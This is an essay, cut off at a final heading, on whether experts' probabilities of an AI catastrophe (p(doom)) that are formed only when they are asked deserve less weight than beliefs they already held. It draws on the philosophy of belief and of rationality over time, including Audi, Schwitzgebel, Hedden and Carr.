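# Whether credences formed at the moment of elicitation deserve less weight

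## What happens when an expert is asked for a probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.1, or 10%, that it will rain tomorrow thinks dry weather is nine times as likely as rain. Elicitation means asking people for such probabilities in a survey, an interview or a structured procedure. Researchers use it when past cases are too few, or too unlike the present one, to yield a frequency, and they have often used it for questions about the future of artificial intelligence.

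*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual case for expert surveys, which is that they "capture the beliefs" of specialists who know the technology at first hand. This assumes that the beliefs exist before the survey, but many experts have no numerical probability of an AI catastrophe in mind until someone asks for one, and they then work it out or guess. Whether such a figure deserves less weight than an opinion the expert already held is disputed.

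### p(doom) and the events behind it

The dispute matters most for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as insiders' shorthand and reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), publicly supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger on the probability of that outcome: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

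His statement gives an event (the death of all humans through AI), a period (ten years) and a lower bound on the probability, since "more than 10%" is compatible with both 11% and 60%. Readers need to keep all three together, but it is easy to change one when restating the claim. A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a chance of more than 10% that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

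The largest survey of AI researchers asked about a different event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Random subsets of them received different wordings of a question about extinction. Some were asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this wording, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

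The survey's event is wider than Hubinger's in two ways. It includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their own affairs, and it has no deadline. Everything that would count as Hubinger's event would also count as the survey's, so a consistent person can't give Hubinger's a higher probability. She might well give 2% to Hubinger's and 10% to the survey's. Comparing Hubinger's "over 10%" with the researchers' "5%" as if both were for the same event therefore understates how far apart they are.

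Other public figures define their forecasts even more loosely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20% for human extinction, next to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". It is hard to say what would make Amodei's forecast come true. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked its panel about an event that anyone could check, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. In the survey wave of May and June 2026, the median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Those percentages are high because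 the threshold for harm is low, and they are not estimates of p(doom).

The probability an expert gives can depend heavily on how a term is defined. In Shapira's interview *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan gave a 5% probability to a future in which a silicon substrate has replaced every human body by 2050, but exactly zero to doom by that date. Many listeners would have counted that future as doom. A commenter in the online discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* similarly complains that people use the term for an AI takeover, for extinction, and for the loss of all future value, which the commenter thinks have quite different probabilities.

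### Four ways of arriving at an answer

Even after an interviewer has fixed the event and the deadline, the expert may come to her number in four quite different ways.

The expert may recall a probability she had already settled on. Some people chose a figure long ago, perhaps because others kept asking. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* sets out its writer's expectations about AI, including the reasons for allowing for very late dates, past 2045. Anyone who has written such a post can answer the next interviewer from memory. Such a figure is a standing credence, meaning one the person already had before the question, whether or not she was thinking of it when asked.

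An expert may instead have a firm opinion that she has never put a number on, and derive a number from it when asked. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Under that condition, his view rules out 30% but is consistent with both 55% and 90%, so an interviewer who presses for a figure is asking for more precision than his statement gives. Similarly, Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, as expecting that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, but he gives no probability that they will build it that way.

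Conduct can also show that someone held a view before being asked for a probability, even if the number may be new. Asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, Nate Soares, who works on alignment at the nonprofit MIRI, answered "more than 50%". Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports that he also said in the interview that he had put nothing into his retirement account for a decade. This shows that he had made up his mind about the danger before the interview, though he may have come up with the number during it.

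An existing credence is harder to report when a person has more than one view of the question. The philosopher Carlsmith describes a gut feeling about doom that is more sceptical than his considered opinion, and over the years he has come to give the gut feeling less weight. The probability that someone in that position gives depends partly on which of the two he consults.

An expert with no view on the question may work one out from things she already knows. She has read the papers, used the systems and followed the arguments, but has never drawn them together into a probability of catastrophe. One common method is decomposition, which means estimating the parts of a quantity or probability and combining them arithmetically. The commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thinks about takeover in this way, with separate risks for the case in which AI systems scheme against their developers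 and the case in which they do not, and for the case in which a responsible company leads its rivals by three years. The expert could instead make a holistic judgment, which is a direct estimate of the whole. With either method, she forms a new credence only because somebody asked, and she bases it on evidence she already had.

The remaining possibility is that she says a number with almost no thought. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks why people should not "just make up a number", and some probably do. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objects to the social norm of asking for "off-the-cuff numbers" because asking makes them look more important than they are. Some of these answers may not express a credence at all. Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is closer to "I can't rule it out" than to a claim about one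 chance in ten. Harford adds that people make predictions as small talk, or to win attention and improve their reputation. The problems with an insincere forecast have little to do with when the forecaster thought of it.

The disagreement about credences formed on request concerns experts who had no probability in mind before the question, but who read one off an opinion they already held or work one out from what they already knew. Such cases are probably common, given that only a small minority of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed reported having thought extensively about AI's social impacts. The complaint does not apply to experts who recall a probability, because a recalled probability is by definition a standing credence. Few people would defend giving much weight to a number that its author barely considered.

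These processes can overlap. An expert who starts from "fairly unlikely" and then adjusts for two recent developments is putting a number on an existing judgment and revising that judgment at the same time. Someone who half remembers having said "10 or 15" on a podcast is partly recalling an old estimate and partly forming a new one. The person who receives the answer usually cannot tell how it was formed, because a survey form records only the percentage.

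### Three experts who say 10%

Suppose an interviewer asks three experts who know the same literature, Ruth, Tomas and Ines, for the probability that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, by 2100. Each says 10%. This figure is realistic. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and a quarter were 25% or higher.

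Ruth has held her figure for years. She has given it in talks and at dinners, and she recalls it without effort.

Tomas had no figure until the interviewer asked. He took twenty minutes over it and split the question into parts. He put the probability that AI systems surpass people at nearly all work well before 2100 at 0.8. If that happens, he thought, the probability that people lose control of those systems is 0.25, and if they do lose control, the probability that extinction or permanent disempowerment follows is 0.5. Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier steps have occurred, so he could multiply them:

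0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10

This is a Fermi estimate, a rough figure reached by multiplying a few approximate factors. The product covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out others, such as a group using AI to design a biological weapon. Tomas judged these unlikely enough to ignore, which is another estimate, though it doesn't appear in the calculation.

Ines said "10%" within five seconds. She had no remembered figure and no time to calculate one. In five seconds she could have consulted a settled sense that the danger is real but unlikely, or just picked a round number. The interviewer had only the pause to judge by and could not tell which she did.

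The three experts' answers differ in several ways that might affect how much a reader should trust them, and an answer that is stronger in one respect may be weaker in another. Ruth's number is the oldest, but Tomas may have put more thought into his in twenty minutes than Ruth has put into hers since she adopted it. She may have first arrived at it after a month of reading, or in five seconds. Tomas can show his reasoning, so a critic can challenge his 0.25. Ruth may have had equally good reasons that she no longer remembers.

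A reader who distrusts all three estimates can still ask whether one is worse than the others because of when it was formed. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should distrust such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from records and physics. For extinction through AI, the essay argues, there are no similar past events and no theory to calculate from, so the published probabilities come from no validated method and may be only guesses. Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". This objection concerns the subject matter, so it applies to Ruth's long-held 10% as much as to the 10% that Ines produced on the spot.

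There are two rival answers to that narrower question. One is that numbers people form on request are inferior to standing beliefs, so a reader should give Tomas's and Ines's numbers less weight than Ruth's. The other is that forming a number on request is ordinary belief formation, so having done it during the interview shouldn't count against Tomas and Ines.

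## The difference between a belief already held and one formed when asked

Both answers assume that we can tell a belief someone already held from one formed because of the question. This seems easy at first, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. A sleeping woman still believes that her sister lives in Cardiff, and will say so if someone wakes her and asks. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person has it in mind, and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this even when he isn't thinking about it, which is most of the time, just as salt is soluble even when dry.

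Someone with a standing belief is ready to have a certain thought when the occasion arises. But people are also ready to have countless thoughts that have never occurred to them, and it is much less clear that they already believe those things.

### Stored beliefs and readiness to believe

The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished the two conditions in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (*Noûs*, 1994). A person with a dispositional belief has it in memory but is not thinking of it. A person with a disposition to believe does not yet have the belief but would form it on considering the matter. In *Belief, faith, and acceptance* (2007), Audi adds that "occurrent" and "dispositional" name two ways of holding a belief, actively in mind or just in memory, and that treating them as two kinds of belief causes trouble.

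The sleeping woman has a dispositional belief about where her sister lives. Suppose she has never wondered whether her sister's street has more than four lampposts. She has walked down it many times, and if someone asked, she would picture it and conclude that it does. Until then she has only a disposition to believe this, because she has the information she needs but hasn't drawn the conclusion.

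In Audi's terms, a standing credence is dispositional. Before being asked, an expert who forms a credence on request had at most a disposition to form it.

### Zebras, sums and catastrophes

Daniel Dennett's well-known example is the claim that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Nearly everyone agrees at once, though hardly anyone has thought about it before. It would be strange to say that the question taught them this, but just as strange to say that they had the claim in memory all along, because they would then need separate memories that zebras do not wear trousers, that giraffes do not wear overcoats, and so on without end.

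Some philosophers say that people believe such things tacitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett's work suggests testing this by whether a person could swiftly derive the claim from something she explicitly believes. Someone who believes that there are eight planets would then also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that people may tacitly believe that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, because they would have agreed if anyone had raised it. On Audi's distinction, someone who has never considered whether zebras wear overcoats has only a disposition to believe that they don't. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, since both apply to a person who has never thought about the matter and would answer correctly without effort.

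A sum is harder to classify. Suppose someone adds 245 and 382 for the first time. She adds the hundreds to get 500, adds 45 and 82 to get 127, and arrives at 627. She could already add, so in one sense she had everything she needed beforehand. Few people would say she already believed that 245 + 382 = 627, yet her case differs from the zebra case only in the time and effort it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that swiftness is a matter of degree, and an accountant may see the answer to this sum as fast as most people see the answer about zebras. If swift derivation is the test of tacit belief, no sharp line separates what a person tacitly believes from what she could merely work out.

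An expert's knowledge of AI doesn't settle the probability of an AI catastrophe, and this difference from both examples matters more than speed. What people know about zebras settles the question about overcoats, and the rules of arithmetic settle the sum, so anyone who gives another answer has made a mistake. An expert who says 10% has to decide which routes to catastrophe to consider and how far to trust each argument. On another afternoon she might have reached 6% or 15% from the same knowledge without making any error that a colleague could point to. It is therefore hard to maintain that she tacitly believed the 10% already, since nothing she believed before the question supports 10% over nearby numbers.

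She may already have held part of her answer, if she had a firm opinion and only lacked a number for it. Her rough view is then a standing belief and her exact figure is new, so there may be no single answer to whether "her p(doom)" existed before the interview.

### Why "she would have said 10%" proves little

An expert may not have a standing credence even if she would have given the same number yesterday, because that can be true of people on both sides of Audi's line. Ruth, who has held her 10% for years, would have remembered it yesterday. Tomas, who took twenty minutes to calculate his, would probably have done the same calculation and reached the same result. "Would answer 10% if asked" is true of them both because it leaves out how they would arrive at the answer. Similarly, someone who would solve a crossword clue if she saw it does not already know the solution.

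Ruth and Tomas would have acted differently even before anyone asked them for an estimate. If a colleague had mentioned in passing that he put the risk at 25%, Ruth would have noticed at once that his figure was higher than hers, while Tomas would have had to stop and work out whether he agreed.

Research on memory makes the line even harder to draw. Audi's distinction relies on the idea that people store beliefs in memory and later retrieve them. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, reviews psychological work that contradicts the simple version of this idea. People typically keep the gist of what they learn and lose much of the rest. When they recall it, they fill in details from their other knowledge and their current situation, so a leading question can change what they remember. They also judge how confident they are in a memory at the time of recall. Frise concludes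 that if believing something requires a matching representation in memory, people have few or no stored beliefs, except possibly well-memorised facts.

If this applies to credences, it matters a good deal, because a credence is itself a degree of confidence. Ruth may remember the figure 10% the way she remembers a phone number, while how likely a catastrophe seems to her depends partly on what she has read that week. She would then be repeating an old number that may not match her present confidence. Recall differs less from fresh judgment than Audi's distinction suggests.

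The psychological evidence does not show that every belief is new when someone expresses it. Frise considers the view that a belief is a set of dispositions, which a person can have without storing an exact copy of anything, and on that view standing beliefs are compatible with the evidence. He also keeps a distinction close to Audi's. Memory enables people to think many things they have never thought, and he argues that it would be absurd to say they already believe them all.

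### Answering by looking at the world

Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a person asked whether he thinks a third world war is coming usually considers whether one is coming, rather than searching his mind for a belief about it. He thinks about the same things, such as alliances and weapons, that he would think about if asked simply whether a war was coming. Once he has reached a view about the war, he can say what he believes.

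An expert asked "What is your p(doom)?" can answer by considering how probable a catastrophe is. She thinks about how quickly AI systems are improving and whether anyone can control them. When she settles on 10%, she forms a belief and learns what it is in a single step. Researchers who try to record experts' beliefs will therefore often cause the beliefs they record.

People form beliefs when asked in ordinary conversation, as well as in surveys and in the case of AI. If a friend asks a man whether he thinks the new café will last, he might consider its location and prices and then answer. He isn't pretending that he already had an opinion, and his friend would find it odd to object that he had only just formed one. Evans's point therefore supports the view that answering on request is ordinary belief formation. But people often form bad views in this ordinary way too, and whether a belief's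 worth depends on when it was formed is a separate question.

Evans's description does not fit every case. Someone who thought about the risk at length last year and put it at 5% may now answer "5%" from memory, without thinking about AI. If the interviewer then asks whether she still thinks so, she will probably have to consider AI again.

The method also fails for past beliefs. To find out what she thought last month, the expert has to remember it or look at her notes, since thinking about AI today will tell her only what she thinks today. This makes it hard for researchers to learn whether a respondent had a view before the survey began, because someone who has just reasoned her way to 10% may sincerely report that she had thought so all along.

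Self-deception is a more troubling exception. An engineer at an AI company might consider the arguments carefully and sincerely conclude that the risk is 1%, yet sleep badly after each new model comes out, change the subject when her children ask about her work, and feel relieved whenever her employer delays a release. She has learned what she is prepared to conclude from the evidence, but her friends may reasonably doubt that this is what she believes.

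### When a judgment becomes a belief

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates judgment from belief. A judgment is a momentary event in which someone considers a claim and endorses it. Believing the claim is a lasting pattern in how the person acts, feels and reasons. He describes Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have convinced that death is not bad. Kaipeng judges this sincerely every time he thinks about it, yet he trembles on the battlefield and goes to some trouble to stay alive. In another example, Ben learns from an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but he still drives towards the bridge for the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks such people are in between believing and not believing what they judge, so it is not quite right to say either.

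Judgments often turn into beliefs immediately. When someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, he starts taking his questions to John and putting his forms in John's box. A belief can also be brief. Schwitzgebel allows that Ben may fully believe that the bridge is closed while he is reading the email, because all his reactions fit that belief then. Afterward, Ben may return to the in-between state.

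An expert who sincerely answers "10%" has therefore made a judgment, and whether it is also a belief depends on the rest of her thought and behaviour. Giving the answer may itself help to make these consistent with it. Schwitzgebel cites several philosophers, among them Richard Moran, who hold that saying what one believes is a kind of commitment, which obliges the speaker to think and act accordingly from then on. Not all experts will do so, since some will soon forget the number they gave.

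In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that to believe something is to fit its stereotype closely enough, so an answer formed when asked has become a belief once the person does so. People who believe there is beer in the fridge, for example, tend to go there when they want a beer, to feel surprise if they find none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single item is essential, and a feeling of inner agreement is not enough by itself, because people sometimes feel it towards sentences they do not understand. Elsewhere Schwitzgebel counts building one's plans on a claim among the marks of believing it. These signs need some adjustment before they can be applied to a probability.

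The simplest sign that a credence was already held is that it persists. A month later, the expert still thinks the risk of catastrophe is about one in ten, without working it out again. A repeated answer is weak evidence of this, since Tomas could redo his multiplication every month and get 0.10 each time without holding any view in between. It is better evidence if the expert uses the figure unprompted, for example when she reads a colleague's estimate and immediately finds it too low.

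A credence can also guide planning. Soares's decade without saving for retirement is a dramatic example, and a more ordinary one is a funder who starts giving more to safety research because she now puts the risk at 10%. But planning is evidence of a credence only when the choice depends on it. A sixty-year-old who puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% has little reason to change her pension, so her continued contributions are almost no evidence of her credence.

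Surprise is harder to use as a test for a probability than for a belief about beer. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% probability expects it not to happen, but would not be astonished if it did. The test works better before the outcome is known. She might be surprised, for example, when a colleague she respects, who has read everything she has, puts the probability at one in ten thousand.

Finally, she should accept what her credence implies. If she gives 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, she should give 90% to neither happening by then, and no more than 10% to extinction alone by 2050. An expert who gives 15% to extinction by 2050 a minute later, without noticing the inconsistency, has not connected her 10% to the rest of her thinking.

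A newly formed belief can show all these signs. Audi distinguishes between how deeply rooted a belief is, meaning how hard it is to remove, how much of a person's other thought and conduct rests on it, and how strongly she feels it to be true. Beliefs from perception are often deeply rooted as soon as they form, at least while the person still sees or hears the thing in question. For example, a woman who hears her smoke alarm forms a new belief and immediately acts on it by getting out of bed.

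### An objection to Schwitzgebel's account

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that most beliefs have no typical pattern of behaviour and feeling. What people do because of a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Most people who think a cup contains hemlock will leave it alone, but Socrates knew what was in his cup and drank it. Someone who believes it is half past six in the morning may jump out of bed or go back to sleep. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a typical pattern because so many people like beer and share the same customs about guests.

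The objection is strongest for historical and theoretical beliefs. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any effect on most people's lives, and about all they tend to do with the belief is say yes when someone asks. Moore and Botterill call this a quiz-game version of the account. They do not discuss p(doom), but the same point applies to it. For a researcher who works on image compression and never thinks about policy, a 10% credence in catastrophe may be as remote from daily life as Napoleon's death. If answering the question is the only behaviour that goes with the belief, everybody who answers sincerely has it, and there is no difference between judging and believing.

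Schwitzgebel has a partial reply, because his stereotypes hold only if all else is equal. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may not offer any to a guest and may even deny having any, but this is no reason to doubt that he believes the beer is there. He behaves oddly only when he might have to share, and in private he still thinks and reacts like someone who believes he has beer. The stereotype also includes private feelings and inferences. The image-compression researcher could therefore believe her 10% estimate without acting on it, provided that she reasons from it when the subject comes up and would be surprised by evidence that it was badly wrong.

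This account handles the Joe case better than the Napoleon case. A theoretical belief shows up in inference and surprise as well as in answers to quiz questions, but that is still not a rich pattern. Moore and Botterill object that if every reaction depends on the person's other attitudes, a full description of the pattern becomes hopelessly long. They hold that a belief is a mental representation that, together with other mental states, causes behaviour.

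This dispute matters less than one might expect for judging whether an answer has become a belief. Moore and Botterill accept that behaviour and reactions are evidence of belief, because beliefs help to cause them. On their view, an expert's estimate of 10% becomes a belief when she retains it in a form that continues to influence her. The evidence would still be that the estimate persists and affects what she plans, what she infers and what surprises her. They also accept that some cases are unclear, such as when a person can now identify a university friend's name only by picking it from a list. Their objection does show that the absence of these signs is weak evidence that someone lacks a belief. If a credence would make little difference to someone's life even if she held it firmly, an observer cannot conclude from her unchanged life that she does not hold it.

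### Which side typical p(doom) answers fall on

The difference between having a belief and being ready to form one is clear at the extremes. Someone who has published the same estimate every year since 2020 has a standing credence, while someone who had never heard of AI risk and spends half an hour with the arguments before answering has formed a new one. The line is blurred, whichever theory of belief is right, for people who half remember an old figure or who have a firm general opinion but no number. Some philosophers doubt that people have numerical credences at all. If they are right, every p(doom) figure is a rougher attitude expressed as a number.

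Most people who give a p(doom) for the first time are probably in the middle group. They already believe something about the danger, perhaps that it is serious but unlikely, and they turn this into a percentage because the interviewer asks for one. The general opinion is a standing belief, but by Audi's distinction the percentage is not, since before the question they were at most ready to form it, and often just as ready to form a somewhat different one. Well-known figures in the debate are an exception, since they can often answer from memory.

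A credence formed when asked can also become a standing one within a week. If an expert spends twenty minutes working out an answer of 10% for one interviewer on Monday and still holds it on Friday, she will report a standing credence to the next interviewer, with the same number and the same twenty minutes of thought behind it.

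## Whether the time at which a belief was formed bears on its worth

Anyone who thinks that this expert's 10% deserves more weight on Friday than on Monday has to explain what improved during the week. One explanation is that on Friday she was reporting a belief, while on Monday she was still producing one. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. An expert's number deserves weight because it reports what the expert believes.
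2. Before the question, an expert who forms her credence on request had no such belief.
3. What she produces during the interview depends on the interview.
4. Therefore, her number deserves less weight than a report of a standing credence.

### Reporting a belief and using evidence

Tomas believes the 10% he gives after finishing his multiplication, so he is reporting a belief just as Ruth is. The first premise distinguishes them only if it means that a number deserves weight because the expert believed it before anyone asked.

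For some purposes, a credence formed at the moment of elicitation does deserve less weight. A sociologist who wants to explain why researchers joined AI companies in 2020 needs to know what they thought in 2020, and a credence they form today can't explain it. But a reader who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is needs an expert to use her knowledge well, and has no special interest in when she formed her opinion. If a town council asks a structural engineer whether an old bridge will carry a 40-tonne crane, she will probably have no opinion until she has looked at the drawings and done the sums. The council would still rely on her rather than on a councillor who had always felt that the bridge was sound. AI experts lack the engineer's tested methods, so the example is no evidence that p(doom) figures are accurate, but it does show that the lack of a prior opinion is not itself a fault.

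A defender of the premise could reply that people's existing beliefs work as measuring instruments. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) makes a similar comparison, describing the mind as an instrument for assessing uncertainty, much as a ruler is one for length. A thermometer is accurate only after it has been in the room for a while, and perhaps a belief also needs time to respond to what its holder reads. This is a better argument, but it concerns how fully a belief reflects the evidence rather than how long it has been held. Someone can remember a figure for years without letting anything she reads affect it.

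Often the expert forms only her exact figure when asked, and she may have held the rough opinion behind it for years. A reader can treat her 10% as approximate without giving less weight to her view that the risk is substantial.

### How the interview could make an answer worse

Every answer depends trivially on the interview, since nobody would have given it without being asked. The interview can also improve an answer, for example when a question about engineered pathogens reminds an expert of a risk she had forgotten. To support a discount, the third premise has to be the empirical claim that answers formed on request contain more error than recalled ones. Some of that error might be noise, which is scatter unrelated to the evidence, such as the effect of tiredness. Some might be bias, which pushes answers in one direction, as a vivid description of a catastrophe could.

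Researchers could test this claim by asking people beforehand whether they already have a figure, varying the wording of the main question at random, and seeing whether the wording has more effect on those without one. Asking everyone again a month later would be less informative than it seems. Lindley and colleagues note that people tend to remember their earlier answers, so researchers cannot take repeated independent measurements of a credence and average out the errors, as they could with a length. Ruth would say 10% both times because she remembers it, while Tomas might say 10% and then 14%. He would look less reliable, but her consistency is no evidence that her figure was right.

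Ruth's figure was also formed at some point, perhaps when a moderator on a conference panel first asked her for a number, just after another speaker had said 20%. If hearing that number raised hers, her figure has been too high ever since, and she repeats the error each time she gives it.

Fresh answers in a large survey are still a concern, even if each contains no more error than an old one. A slightly leading question may push a thousand researchers' fresh answers in the same direction, and averaging does not remove this shared error. Old figures come from many different conversations and panels, so accidental influences on them may partly cancel. How much they cancel is uncertain, because people who settled on a figure years ago may all have read the same few books.

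### The expert who finished last night

Those who reject the discount can also set out their case as premises:

1. What a credence is worth to someone who wants the truth depends on the evidence behind it and on how well the person used that evidence.
2. A credence that someone formed a minute ago can match an old one in both respects.
3. Therefore, a credence's age counts for nothing in itself.

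Suppose that two experts, Nadia and Joel, have read the same papers and used the same AI systems. Last night, Nadia spent twenty minutes estimating the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 and arrived at 10%. This morning, an interviewer asks them both for that probability. Nadia answers from memory. Joel, who has never considered the question, spends twenty minutes alone, makes the same estimates as Nadia for the same reasons, and also arrives at 10%.

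An interviewer has no reason to trust Nadia's figure more, because nothing makes it more likely to be accurate. She slept between working it out and reporting it, but she did not reconsider it.

Changing the details of the example does not help the case for discounting. If Nadia did her sums before the interview because the interviewer had emailed her the question, she too formed her credence on request. If she did them ten years ago and has not returned to them, her figure leaves out a decade of research that Joel has considered, so its age counts against it.

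Someone might object that in real life, an expert who already had a figure the night before has probably thought more about AI risk than one who had none. That may be true. The example shows that a fresh credence can be as good as an old one, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A reader may still discount fresh answers for lack of thought, provided that he would also discount an old answer that was given just as little thought.

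The premise about evidence and its use faces a different challenge from some philosophers, who think that how rational a belief is depends partly on what the person believed earlier. On this view, Nadia, having settled on 10%, might be obliged to keep to it until she learns something new, whereas Joel had no such obligation when he went into the room. If so, a credence's history matters in a way the premise leaves out.

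### Whether people must be consistent with their earlier beliefs

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that what a person ought to believe now does not depend directly on what she believed before. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden holds that, when we assess someone's rationality, the relation between her present and past time-slices is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In his view, her opinions about her own past beliefs should also play the same role in her thinking as her opinions about other people's beliefs.

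Hedden considers an apparent counterexample. Fickle Frank is a physicist who accepts one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything in between. He seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who disagree in the same way do not. According to Hedden, this is because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. The same evidence requires the same beliefs, whether it belongs to one person at two times or to two people.

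Hedden argues for the view from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a woman enters a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Hedden thinks we can still say what each duplicate ought to believe, because we know what evidence each has.

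This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for changing credences over time. After someone learns E and nothing more, her new credence in a claim H should equal her old credence in H on the assumption that E is true:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Suppose an expert gives a catastrophe a 10% probability overall, but 30% if an AI system escapes its developers' control within five years. If she learns that one has escaped, she should raise her credence to 30%. This rule links a person's credences to her own earlier ones, so we cannot apply it to the duplicates without first deciding whether the woman's credences were theirs. Hedden would replace it with a rule about what a person's present evidence supports.

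The teletransporter gives another version of the Nadia and Joel case. If the woman in New York had held a p(doom) of 10% for years, her duplicate in Los Angeles has a credence that is either years old or a few seconds old, depending on whether she is the same person. It would be strange to wait for an answer to that question before deciding how much to trust her estimate.

However, Hedden's theory supports ignoring a belief's age only indirectly. He is mainly concerned with what a person ought to believe given her evidence, and leaves aside whether she believes it for good reasons. Somebody deciding how far to trust an expert needs to know about her reasons too. Hedden also assumes that a given body of evidence permits only one response. If the evidence about AI permits several figures, an expert could drift between them without being irrational at any one moment. She might then have a reason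 to stay with her first figure, but this would make her more consistent without making her estimate more accurate.

Jennifer Carr's *Don't Stop Believing* defends obligations that hold across time, in response to a movement that includes Hedden and Sarah Moss, who thinks it naive to read conditionalization literally as a rule about credences at two different times. In one of Carr's examples, a man has strong beliefs about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, involuntarily forgets it completely, and remains as confident as before. His beliefs may fit the evidence he has at each moment, yet discarding evidence in this way is a standard example of irrationality. In another, a woman's beliefs change at random every minute. She says she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at every moment, but Carr thinks she is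 plainly doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable.

Even if Carr is right, it does not follow that old credences are better than new ones. Her candidate rule is that people should change their beliefs and credences only by updating on new evidence. In the Bayesian model she uses, a person already has a credence in every proposition under consideration, so nobody forms a first credence. Applied literally to real people, the rule would imply that Joel was wrong to form a view at all, since he gained no evidence in the empty room. That is absurd, so the rule is more plausible as a restriction on how people change credences they already have. On that reading, it could count against Ruth if she kept her 10% while learning things that should have changed it.

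A related view, epistemic conservatism, comes closest to the idea that a belief's age matters. On the traditional version Carr describes, finding that you have a belief gives you some justification for continuing to hold it. But Joel has that justification as soon as he leaves the room. And even if Ruth is entitled to keep her figure because she already holds it, that doesn't give anyone else a reason to rely on it.

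Other critics of Hedden think that obligations across time apply to reasoning as it unfolds. Podgorski argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) that these obligations govern processes. Michael Titelbaum's *Continuing on* (2015) makes the related suggestion that changing one's beliefs while the evidence stays the same is a problem because it undermines reasoning that takes time. Tomas, for example, put the probability that AI systems surpass people at nearly all work at 0.8, and needed that estimate to stay the same while he made the others. If his opinion had drifted to 0.4 by the time he multiplied them, his own views would have implied 5%, and his answer of 10% would have been a mistake. We can check for mistakes of this kind whether someone reasons for twenty minutes in an interview or for ten years at home.

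Reliabilists, who judge a belief by whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, also care about a belief's history. Alvin Goldman, who set out the theory in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), contrasted it with theories that consider only what is true of the believer at the time of the belief. But reliabilists have no reason to prefer a belief just because it is old. Remembering a bad guess accurately does not improve it, so Ruth's figure can be no better than the process by which she first reached it and any later revisions.

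It is harder to say what Tomas's process was. He formed a probability because someone asked him to, but he also multiplied three estimates about a field he knows well. His answer may seem unreliable if we class it with all answers given on request, which include wild guesses, and more reliable if we class it with careful estimates by specialists. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the right class the generality problem. A critic who cites the poor record of off-the-cuff answers has to explain why Tomas's answer belongs with them. Neither class has a record of forecasts about human extinction to check.

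### Reasons that people have forgotten

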